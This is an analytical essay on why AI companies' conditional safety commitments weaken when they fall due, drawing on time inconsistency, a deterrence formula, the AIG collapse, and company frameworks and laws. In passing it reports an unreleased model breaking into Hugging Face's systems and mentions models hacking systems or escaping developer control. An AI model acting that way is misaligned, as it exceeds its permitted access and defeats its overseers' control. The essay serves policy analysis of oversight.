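# Safety commitments that are hardest to enforce when they come due

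## How a promise's trigger can weaken its enforcement

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if a stated event occurs. Insurance policies, guarantees on building work and mutual defence treaties have this form. So do many safety promises from companies developing artificial intelligence (AI). In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky called these if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are.

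A promise that takes effect only if a certain event happens is appealing partly because people who disagree about whether the event will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does, and because the promise requires little in the meantime. But the event can also make the promise more profitable to break and harder to enforce, so a promise that looks sound beforehand can fail when it comes due.

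A roofer might guarantee that if a storm strips tiles from a customer's roof within ten years, the firm will replace them free within a week. The storm damage is the trigger, the event that makes the duty fall due. The contract names an independent surveyor to judge whether the trigger has occurred. The duty is to replace the tiles. The enforcer, meaning whoever can penalize a party for breaking its promise, is the local court, and the penalty is damages. The contract also has an exit, a term that releases the roofer in stated circumstances, here winds above a certain speed.

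The main example in the Carnegie Endowment primer has the same structure. The trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person with no special expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company must then offer the model only in settings where a determined user could not extract that advice, and store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The company would mostly do the judging through its own tests, with outside auditors to come later. The primer also suggests an exit that would release a company from the commitment if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model. In 2024, such commitments largely lacked an enforcer.

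### Why a promisor comes to want out

Someone who breaks a promise of this kind may have made it in good faith. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a plan can be the best one when a government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government's goals have not changed and it understands the economy perfectly. Economists call this time inconsistency.

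Their simplest case is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are up, protecting them is the better policy. People can predict this, so they build anyway, and army engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, it is more efficient to let everyone copy it.

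The algebra behind this is short. Let a government choose policy π₁ now and π₂ later, and let x₁ and x₂ be what the public does in each period. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. When the time comes to set π₂, however, x₁ is already history, and a government doing its best from there on ignores the effect that π₂ had on it. With S as the social goal, and X₁ and X₂ as the rules by which the public decides, the term it leaves out is

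∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁]

that is, the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. Only when this product is zero does the original plan remain the best one. Kydland and Prescott are careful to say that short-sightedness is not the cause. The later government weighs the whole future correctly. It just has no reason to honour expectations that have already done their work.

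A company can also receive the benefit of a safety promise before the promise comes due, for example when it makes the promise to win lighter regulation or the trust of new recruits.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Something therefore has to hold the promisor to the promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right helps a corporation borrow money, because being open to a lawsuit makes its promise to repay believable. He added that a bargain may be impossible to strike if the law will not enforce it, if a contractor has no assets from which to pay damages, or if there is no audience to whom anyone could pledge a reputation. He thought many agreements hold only because both sides expect future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now.

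These considerations fit into one line. A promisor who is simply calculating will keep the promise when

pL + V ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the enforcer imposes the penalty, which includes noticing the breach, proving it and collecting. L is the size of the penalty, and V is the future value of being trusted. G is the gain from breaking the promise, including the time or money saved and whatever the promisor can do with it. Schelling's obstacles correspond to the terms on the left. If courts will not enforce an agreement, p is zero; if a contractor has no assets, L is close to zero; and if there is no audience, V is zero. Schelling was describing bargainers who lack these things at the outset, while the concern here is a promisor who has all of them at signing and loses them when the promise is triggered.

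The formula leaves out conscience and habit, and people do keep promises even when they would be better off breaking them. But whoever relies on a promise can rarely check in advance whether the promisor has a conscience.

Suppose that in an ordinary week the roofing firm would gain 10 (G), in any unit of money, by skipping a free repair. The court would penalise it with probability 0.8 (p), the penalty would be 20, and the firm's reputation is worth 5. Then a storm strips four hundred roofs, and every guarantee falls due at once. Homeowners without guarantees offer the crew several times the usual rate, so G rises to 40. The court has a backlog, so p drops to 0.4. The firm has spent so much on other repairs that a successful claimant could collect only 10. Its reputation is now worth only 2, because the firm may not last the year.

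| | Ordinary week | After the great storm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of penalty (p) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Size of penalty (L) | 20 | 10 |
| Value of being trusted (V) | 5 | 2 |
| Total deterrence (pL + V) | 21 | 6 |
| Gain from breaking (G) | 10 | 40 |
| Margin | +11 | −34 |

The left-hand column is roughly what a customer pictures when signing. The right-hand column is the situation the customer bought the guarantee for.

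A reviewer who checked the guarantee against averages would miss the problem. If conditions like the great storm prevail 10% of the time, average deterrence is 19.5 and the average gain from breaking the guarantee is 13, so it would pass. With these figures, average deterrence exceeds the average gain until storm conditions prevail about 24% of the time. The rarer the disaster, the better the guarantee looks on average, and the less the average shows about whether anyone will come and fix the roof.

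Either a larger gain or weaker deterrence can be enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. If G alone rises to 40, it exceeds the old deterrence of 21. If G stays at 10 while p, L and V fall as in the table, deterrence drops to 6, which is still less than the gain. Stiffer penalties may also help less than they seem to. With p at 0.4 and V at 2, the penalty would have to be 95 to match a gain of 40, but the firm has only 10 left to lose. Even if a court were certain to act, deterrence would rise only to 12. The figures are invented, and nobody can measure V precisely, but the direction of each change is what matters.

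The storm changed every term in the formula at once. In practice, the three main ways a trigger leads to a broken promise are racing, insolvency and a shift of power, and each affects a different part of the formula.

Racing mainly affects G. When a large prize goes to whoever arrives first, a company that spends a month keeping a promise can lose the whole prize. For a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, the capability that triggers the promise may also be the one customers most want to buy. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and argued for them, but he did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he described as including a commitment to pause, has since dropped that commitment.

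Competition can also reduce L years before any trigger. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) warns that competitive pressure can drive a race to the bottom in margining, the practice of requiring collateral from a trading partner to cover possible losses. Banks ask for less collateral to win business, and nobody notices the difference until a client fails.

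Insolvency lowers L, because a claimant will collect nothing from an empty company, whatever a court awards. It also lowers V, because a firm in its last months has few future dealings to protect. A promise to compensate the victims of an accident is especially hard to enforce if the accident is large enough to bankrupt the company that made the promise.

A power shift is a change in relative strength that leaves one party better placed to ignore an agreement. It can lower p because the enforcer may keep all its legal rights but become unable, or afraid, to use them. For example, a government that has come to depend on one company's systems will probably hesitate to shut that company down. Schelling noticed the underlying difficulty in threats of mutual harm. Once such a threat has failed to deter, the party that made it has no incentive to carry it out. So p depends on what the enforcer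 stands to lose when the promise comes due, as well as on its powers. V may shrink too, because a party that has pulled far ahead has less need of anyone's trust.

### Wrong-way risk and AIG

In finance, protection carries wrong-way risk when its provider is most likely to fail just when the buyer needs it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision distinguishes two forms of this risk. In the general form, a trading partner's chance of default rises and falls with the wider market. In the specific form, the nature of the deal itself ties the amount at stake to the partner's chance of default.

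The best-known case is American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and agrees to cover the buyer's loss if a bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that AIG's swaps covered $527 billion at the end of 2007. The damage came mainly from the $78 billion written on securities backed by pools of mortgage bonds and other debts. Other parts of AIG had been buying mortgage securities as investments. Including the swaps, the group's exposure to real estate was almost four times its book equity. A fall in American house prices would therefore increase what AIG owed on the swaps and reduce the value of the assets it could use to pay.

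The collateral terms made this worse. A seller of swaps commonly hands over collateral as the insured asset loses value, so that no large unpaid claim builds up. Most of AIG's contracts let it wait until the fall in value passed a threshold. The threshold was 4% with Goldman Sachs and 8% with Merrill Lynch, as long as AIG kept a credit rating in the AA range, while its deals with Royal Bank of Scotland required it to cover any fall. If AIG's rating slipped, it could owe all the delayed collateral at once. ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a review by the derivatives industry's trade body, found the same flaw in contracts with specialist bond insurers. A downgrade could trigger a collateral call that was meant to protect the insurer's creditors but was large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

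On 15 September 2008, all three rating agencies downgraded AIG. Total collateral calls on the troubled swaps were $8.6 billion higher than three days earlier, and AIG had posted $12.4 billion less than the banks had called for. The rescue began the next day. GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), an audit for Congress, put federal aid at up to $182.3 billion. Part of that aid protected the banks from losses AIG had promised to cover. A vehicle financed largely by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought the insured securities from the banks, which agreed in return to cancel the swaps.

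AIG's case is more complicated than its reputation suggests. AIG also lost at least $21 billion by lending out its insurers' securities and investing the cash collateral in mortgage assets, and borrowers were pulling that cash back in the same weeks. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the missing collateral came to less than 10% of equity at each of the six most exposed banks, so the direct effects of an outright default probably would not have ruined them, though forced sales might have spread the losses. AIG ran short of cash rather than deciding that breach would be profitable. But the buyer of protection is in the same position whether the seller is unable or unwilling to pay.

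AIG does illustrate the trouble with judging a promise under ordinary conditions. In November 2007, according to a ProPublica timeline, the company told regulators it was "highly unlikely" to lose money on the swaps. It had designed them so that its models showed no losses with 99.85% confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments* (2012) offers one reason such figures can mislead: the amount at stake and the chance of default may rise together in a crisis even if they don't move together from day to day. Years of calm data will then reveal very little about how the two behave in a crisis.

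ISDA wanted all reasonably large financial intermediaries to post collateral from the first day, but it doubted that this rule would have prevented the banks' losses on the bond insurers. It put those losses at about $54 billion in accounting charges across 12 banks. The banks already held the mortgages, and once the insurers were in trouble, nobody else would take on the risk.

### Two defects that look similar

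Some promises fail because nobody can say whether the trigger has occurred. Schelling pointed out that if a threat's limits are not objectively defined, both sides will have an interest, when the moment comes, in finding that nobody has crossed them. His example was the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid. In 1950 it announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest, but it had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised any country.

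A vague trigger is a drafting problem, and it exists even when a company is under little pressure to break its promise. The Carnegie Endowment primer shows what better drafting might look like. In its example, a model crosses the line if it gives a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a chance of success above, for instance, 10%. A definition like this helps to settle whether the duty is due, but it doesn't reduce what the company gains by ignoring the duty. The two problems can make each other worse, because a company with a great deal to gain from a lenient reading of a vague trigger will probably find one.

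Other promises never had an enforcer, so pL is zero from the start and only V is left. In the roofer's ordinary week, that would mean 5 against 10. Karnofsky described the corporate AI policies of 2024 as having little outside oversight or enforcement, so they were close to this condition before any trigger arrived. Appointing an enforcer helps only if the enforcer can still act when the duty falls due. The roofer's customer would need to ask how long the queue at the court would be after a great storm, how much money the firm would have left, and how much its crew could earn that week on other roofs.

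## What AI companies and governments have promised, and on what conditions

Seven texts contain most of the conditional promises that AI companies have made or been asked to make. In the oldest, its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to help a rival that is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a company would give away part of any enormous profits. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contain the companies' own rules for dangerous models. Microsoft (2025) announced a contract with OpenAI under which an expert panel would verify that AGI had arrived. On 29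 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI).

Governments have promised much less. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risk, but they set no consequence for a company that crossed one. Trump signed the Accord, but its duties apply to the companies.

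| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Duty | Enforcer | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Nobody named; in practice OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival | None | OpenAI settles the details case by case |
| Windfall clause, proposed 2020 | Profits reach a set share of world output | The firm's accountants | Give away a rising share of profits | Courts, under contract | Book the profits in another company |
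| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk passes a threshold the company chose | The company | Do not develop or deploy the model if the risk stays too high | None | Change approach and explain why |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | The chief executive, on advice | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt | A committee of OpenAI's board | Amend the text, or adjust safeguards to a rival's |
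| Google framework, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Google's governance bodies | Tighter security, and safeguards before release | None outside Google | Rivals fail to adopt similar rules |
| OpenAI contract with Microsoft, 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | An independent expert panel | Revenue sharing ends and some Microsoft rights lapse | Contract law | Both parties agree to amend |
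| White House Accord, 2026 | None beyond training and deploying frontier models | Internal teams and an outside auditor | Run four layers of controls and fix problems | None | No exit terms, because it is voluntary |

### When a model becomes dangerous

The Seoul commitments cover more companies than any of the other promises. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that cannot bring a model's risk back under the threshold must not develop or deploy the model at all.

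Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own threshold, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and decides whether a model has crossed it. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain why. Nobody can fine a signatory or sue it for breach, so in the condition for keeping a promise, pL + V ≥ G, only V, the value of being trusted, counts in favor of keeping it. G, the gain from breaking the promise, rises when a model crosses the threshold, because a model that dangerous will often be the best one the company has.

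OpenAI's framework is far more specific. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model would need.

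The trigger raises G most directly in the self-improvement category. One test for Critical is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, in about four weeks. A company that reached this point would be advancing five times as fast as in 2024, and its own rules would require it to stop. For each month of the halt, it would lose about five months of progress at the 2024 pace.

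At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board may then reverse the decision. The trigger doesn't change the board's formal power, but it makes that power harder to use, because directors who order a halt are shelving the company's most capable model while rivals carry on. That probably lowers p. L was never large, because a reversal takes away the gain from a bad decision without adding a penalty.

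OpenAI can also amend its Preparedness Framework, which it calls a living document. Proposed changes go through the advisory group to the leadership, like any other decision. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. When it announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, it had already concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said it had written most of the framework in 2023 and that the rules no longer suited its newer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of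 the company's models to do so.

The 2025 text required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models. It did not specify any itself, so some rewriting was needed before a halt could end. But the company that owes the duty also controls its wording. A company usually loses less trust by openly amending a promise than by breaking it, so when G jumps, amending is the better option for the company.

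Google's framework has much the same structure. It defines critical capability levels and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. A model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts the case that its safeguards are adequate. Google also aims to inform the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Here too, the trigger mainly changes G. Google and OpenAI differ more in how they allow themselves to respond to competitors.

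### When a rival goes first

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to back that up. When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. The terms are stricter than that suggests, except that the rival need only have developed such a system, not released it.

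Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and the rival's rate 2. If OpenAI adjusted its safeguards, the requirement to be more protective than the rival would allow a drop to 3. Only the requirement about overall risk could keep the level higher, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. A careless rival therefore lowers the minimum for every company with a similar clause.

The framework also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it includes the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If that risk is already high enough, one more model adds less to it, and the group may accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI does not have to announce anything or stay ahead of its rivals at this stage.

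Google's allowance is broader and vaguer. The company argues that some protections lose much of their value to society if only one developer applies them, so it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry. It warns that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It sets no test for when others have fallen short and no minimum level of protection that it will keep whatever they do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also makes an allowance for what rivals do.

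A rival's release raises G, the gain from breaking the commitment, because the company now loses customers as well as time with every week it spends on safeguards. These clauses lower G by reducing what the company must do. The company becomes more likely to keep its word, but the public gets less from the promise when at least two developers have dangerous models.

### When general AI is close

In its Charter, OpenAI responds to the same rivalry in the opposite way, by committing to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the specifics case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

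That trigger is a forecast about another developer's largely private research. The Charter does not specify who makes the forecast, so OpenAI presumably would, and it would also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. The rival has no contract under which it could sue. G would be close to its peak, because OpenAI would have to abandon its founding goal when that goal was perhaps two years away. V might be low, since a company that expects AGI to remake the economy may not expect many more ordinary years in which a good reputation is useful. OpenAI would be behind its rival, so the usual worry that a company has become too powerful for its enforcer does not apply, but the Charter does not provide an enforcer in any case.

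OpenAI once paired the clause with a cap on shareholders' returns, which acted directly on G. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap was meant to remove the incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophic. If investors can earn only so much, winning the race is worth less to them. OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares when it reorganised in October 2025.

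The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company now also has a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). None of its five principles includes a promise to help a rival win. Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a looser idea than the Charter clause, with no stated trigger, and it would not require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promises transparency about when, how and why the principles change, but he neither repeals the Charter clause nor explains how it fits with the new list.

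The arrival of AGI was also a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and there the parties put far more effort into deciding how to establish it. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would have arrived once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

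In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service would last until AGI. Its rights to the models and products would run through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

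Under these terms, OpenAI could save money by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could keep receiving money by denying that AGI had arrived. The trigger would therefore raise G for both companies, because each stands to gain more from a dispute as the technology becomes more valuable. The panel would raise p, because an outside finding makes a breach easier to prove. L should also hold up, because both companies are large and have assets to pursue. Of the promises in the table, this one was the most likely to remain enforceable once triggered.

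The panel arrangement seems to have lasted six months. As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the exclusive rights. But the announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel, or the rights to confidential research methods, which had also depended on the panel's finding, so some part of the clause could survive in the unpublished contract.

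The two companies that made the contract removed the trigger by agreeing to change the terms, as parties to a contract generally can, so neither had to breach it. Anyone else who had hoped the clause would keep AGI from becoming one company's commercial property had no right to object.

### When profits become enormous

The windfall clause has the most measurable trigger of the seven. O'Keefe and colleagues tied it to a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The money would go toward benefiting humanity broadly. They wanted companies to sign while profits on this scale still looked remote, because the promise would then cost very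 little.

If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $500 billion would owe $4 billion, which is 1% of the $400 billion above the first threshold. A company with four times the profits, $2 trillion, would owe $209 billion, about 52 times as much, with $9 billion due on the first taxable band and $200 billion on the next.

AIG's swaps came due as the insurer's own assets were losing value. The windfall clause, a contract with a clear trigger, instead falls due only when the payer is rich, so a court that ruled against the company could collect in full, and L is as solid as it could be. But G rises steeply with profits, since it includes the whole unpaid bill. And p is likely to fall, because the company would be at its most powerful when the payment came due. If it earned $2 trillion a year, it would have a larger income than all but a handful of governments. It could afford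 to fight the claim for decades, or move its profits to an affiliate that had never signed, and the state whose courts heard the case might depend on its products and taxes. V could fall too.

### Duties without a trigger

The White House Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on Truth Social. The industry signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and should make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that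 these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The text leaves open turning the measures into law eventually, but for now creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty. Trump told reporters that the agreement was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

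These duties apply from the start, so no single event makes them all fall due, and a company can meet most of them in a quiet month at modest cost. But the duty to fix problems comes due when somebody finds one. If an auditor finds a serious fault in a model the week before its launch, fixing it may mean a delay, and G rises by whatever the delay would cost. The Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. It also states no penalty, so pL is close to zero. That leaves V, which here includes the goodwill of an administration that supports the rapid expansion of data centres. This goodwill could be worth a great deal to the signatories, but the published terms do not make it depend on whether they fix the faults their auditors find.

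## The view that only law can hold companies to such promises

Some critics think careful drafting cannot make promises like these reliable while the company keeps control of them. A company that writes its own rule, decides whether a model has triggered it, and can change the text at any time never has to break its word. When the promise becomes hard to keep, the company amends it, and nobody can point to a breach.

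Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, made this case against Dario Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company. Karpf liked the proposals in the abstract and believed that Amodei meant them, but thought they were all "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made an earlier version of the argument in July 2024, which Gallagher quotes with approval in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and chip suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that cut their returns. On this view, even a company that starts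 out caring about safety must act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier.

Pressure can also affect how a company judges whether its commitment has been triggered. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence that the pressure existed, not that it changed any decisions. But a company that finds its model just below the threshold doesn't have to act on the commitment, and outsiders have little way of telling whether the finding is honest.

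In the formula pL + V ≥ G, the term pL applies only to a breach, so a company that amends first avoids it.

### What law adds

Amodei had offered bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators, since some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replied that supervisors sit in banks only because the government requires it, backed by the threat of heavy fines. Without that legal pressure, he expected the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

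Under a statute, an official who does not work for the company can investigate and sue, which raises p. The legislature sets L, and the company cannot change it. The effect on G may be larger, because the law also binds rivals. Suppose a month's delay costs a company 40 while its rivals keep selling, and 30 of that comes from customers who switch. If the same law delays every comparable model, those customers have no better model to switch to, and the delay costs the company 10.

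Amodei himself now accepts much of this view. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

As of December 2026, the main laws that apply to frontier developers differ a good deal in what they require and how much they can cost a developer.

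| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Top fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
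| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), covers companies that break their own frameworks, so promises that were once voluntary can now be enforced. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours but, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* points out, gives private citizens no right to sue.

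The fines are small relative to revenue. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and New York's about 79 minutes. Both sums are fixed, so they matter less as a company grows, and a company whose models are reaching dangerous capabilities is probably growing fast. Europe's maximum is 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue for a company of any size. (The European maximum of 7% is for banned uses of AI.) The Commission uses the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales have since tripled would lose less than four days of current revenue.

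Earlier versions of both state laws set much larger maximum fines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that legislators cut the top fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. In New York, the maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the governor's softer approach to pressure from technology companies and others. So companies can weaken the penalty years before any trigger, much as banks bargained away collateral in good times.

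SB 53 also leaves open the escape that most worries the critics. A company chooses its own thresholds and may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the framework could cost the company $1 million, but amending it brings only some embarrassment. Gallagher adds that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy it, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed policy stayed voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic was complying with the law.

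The policy writer Dean Ball has defended this looseness, arguing that the technology changes too fast for officials to fix the best standards in law. Gallagher partly agrees, but points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and the audited companies do neither. New York may move in that direction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial regulator's rulemaking power as broad. The EU Act already avoids the problem in part. Its duty to reduce systemic risk is in the statute, so a company cannot remove it by editing its own policy.

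### When the government is in the race too

A law is also a conditional commitment, in which the government promises to punish a company that does certain things. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government had the legal power to refuse to build levees, but built them once that had become the better policy. A government that thinks it is racing another country to develop AI may likewise choose not to enforce its law, because halting its own leading company would set it back in the race.

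The United States has already withdrawn one set of legal duties on AI companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This is only partial evidence that a race to lead in AI leads governments to undo such laws. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and the change of party explains the timing better than any new development in AI. But the order that replaced it three days later aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

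State laws have been harder to remove. A 2025 Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI statutes for ten years, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported, but senators voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. That December, Trump signed an order meant to take AI regulation away from the states. Barely a week later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. A statute is much safer than an executive order, though not permanent, because a president can cancel an order alone, while removing SB 53 takes an act of Congress or a victory in court.

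Federal enforcement would also depend on the president. Stanton notes that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and that Republicans, following his lead, have done little to limit AI development by law. Even a government that adopted strict rules might relax them if China came close to catching up in AI, which is also when American companies would have the most to gain from ignoring them.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

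On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

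The power to block a model is worth having because a company with enough to gain may pay a fine, whereas a block that comes in time takes the gain away, however large it is. How well the power works then depends on p, the chance that somebody uses it.

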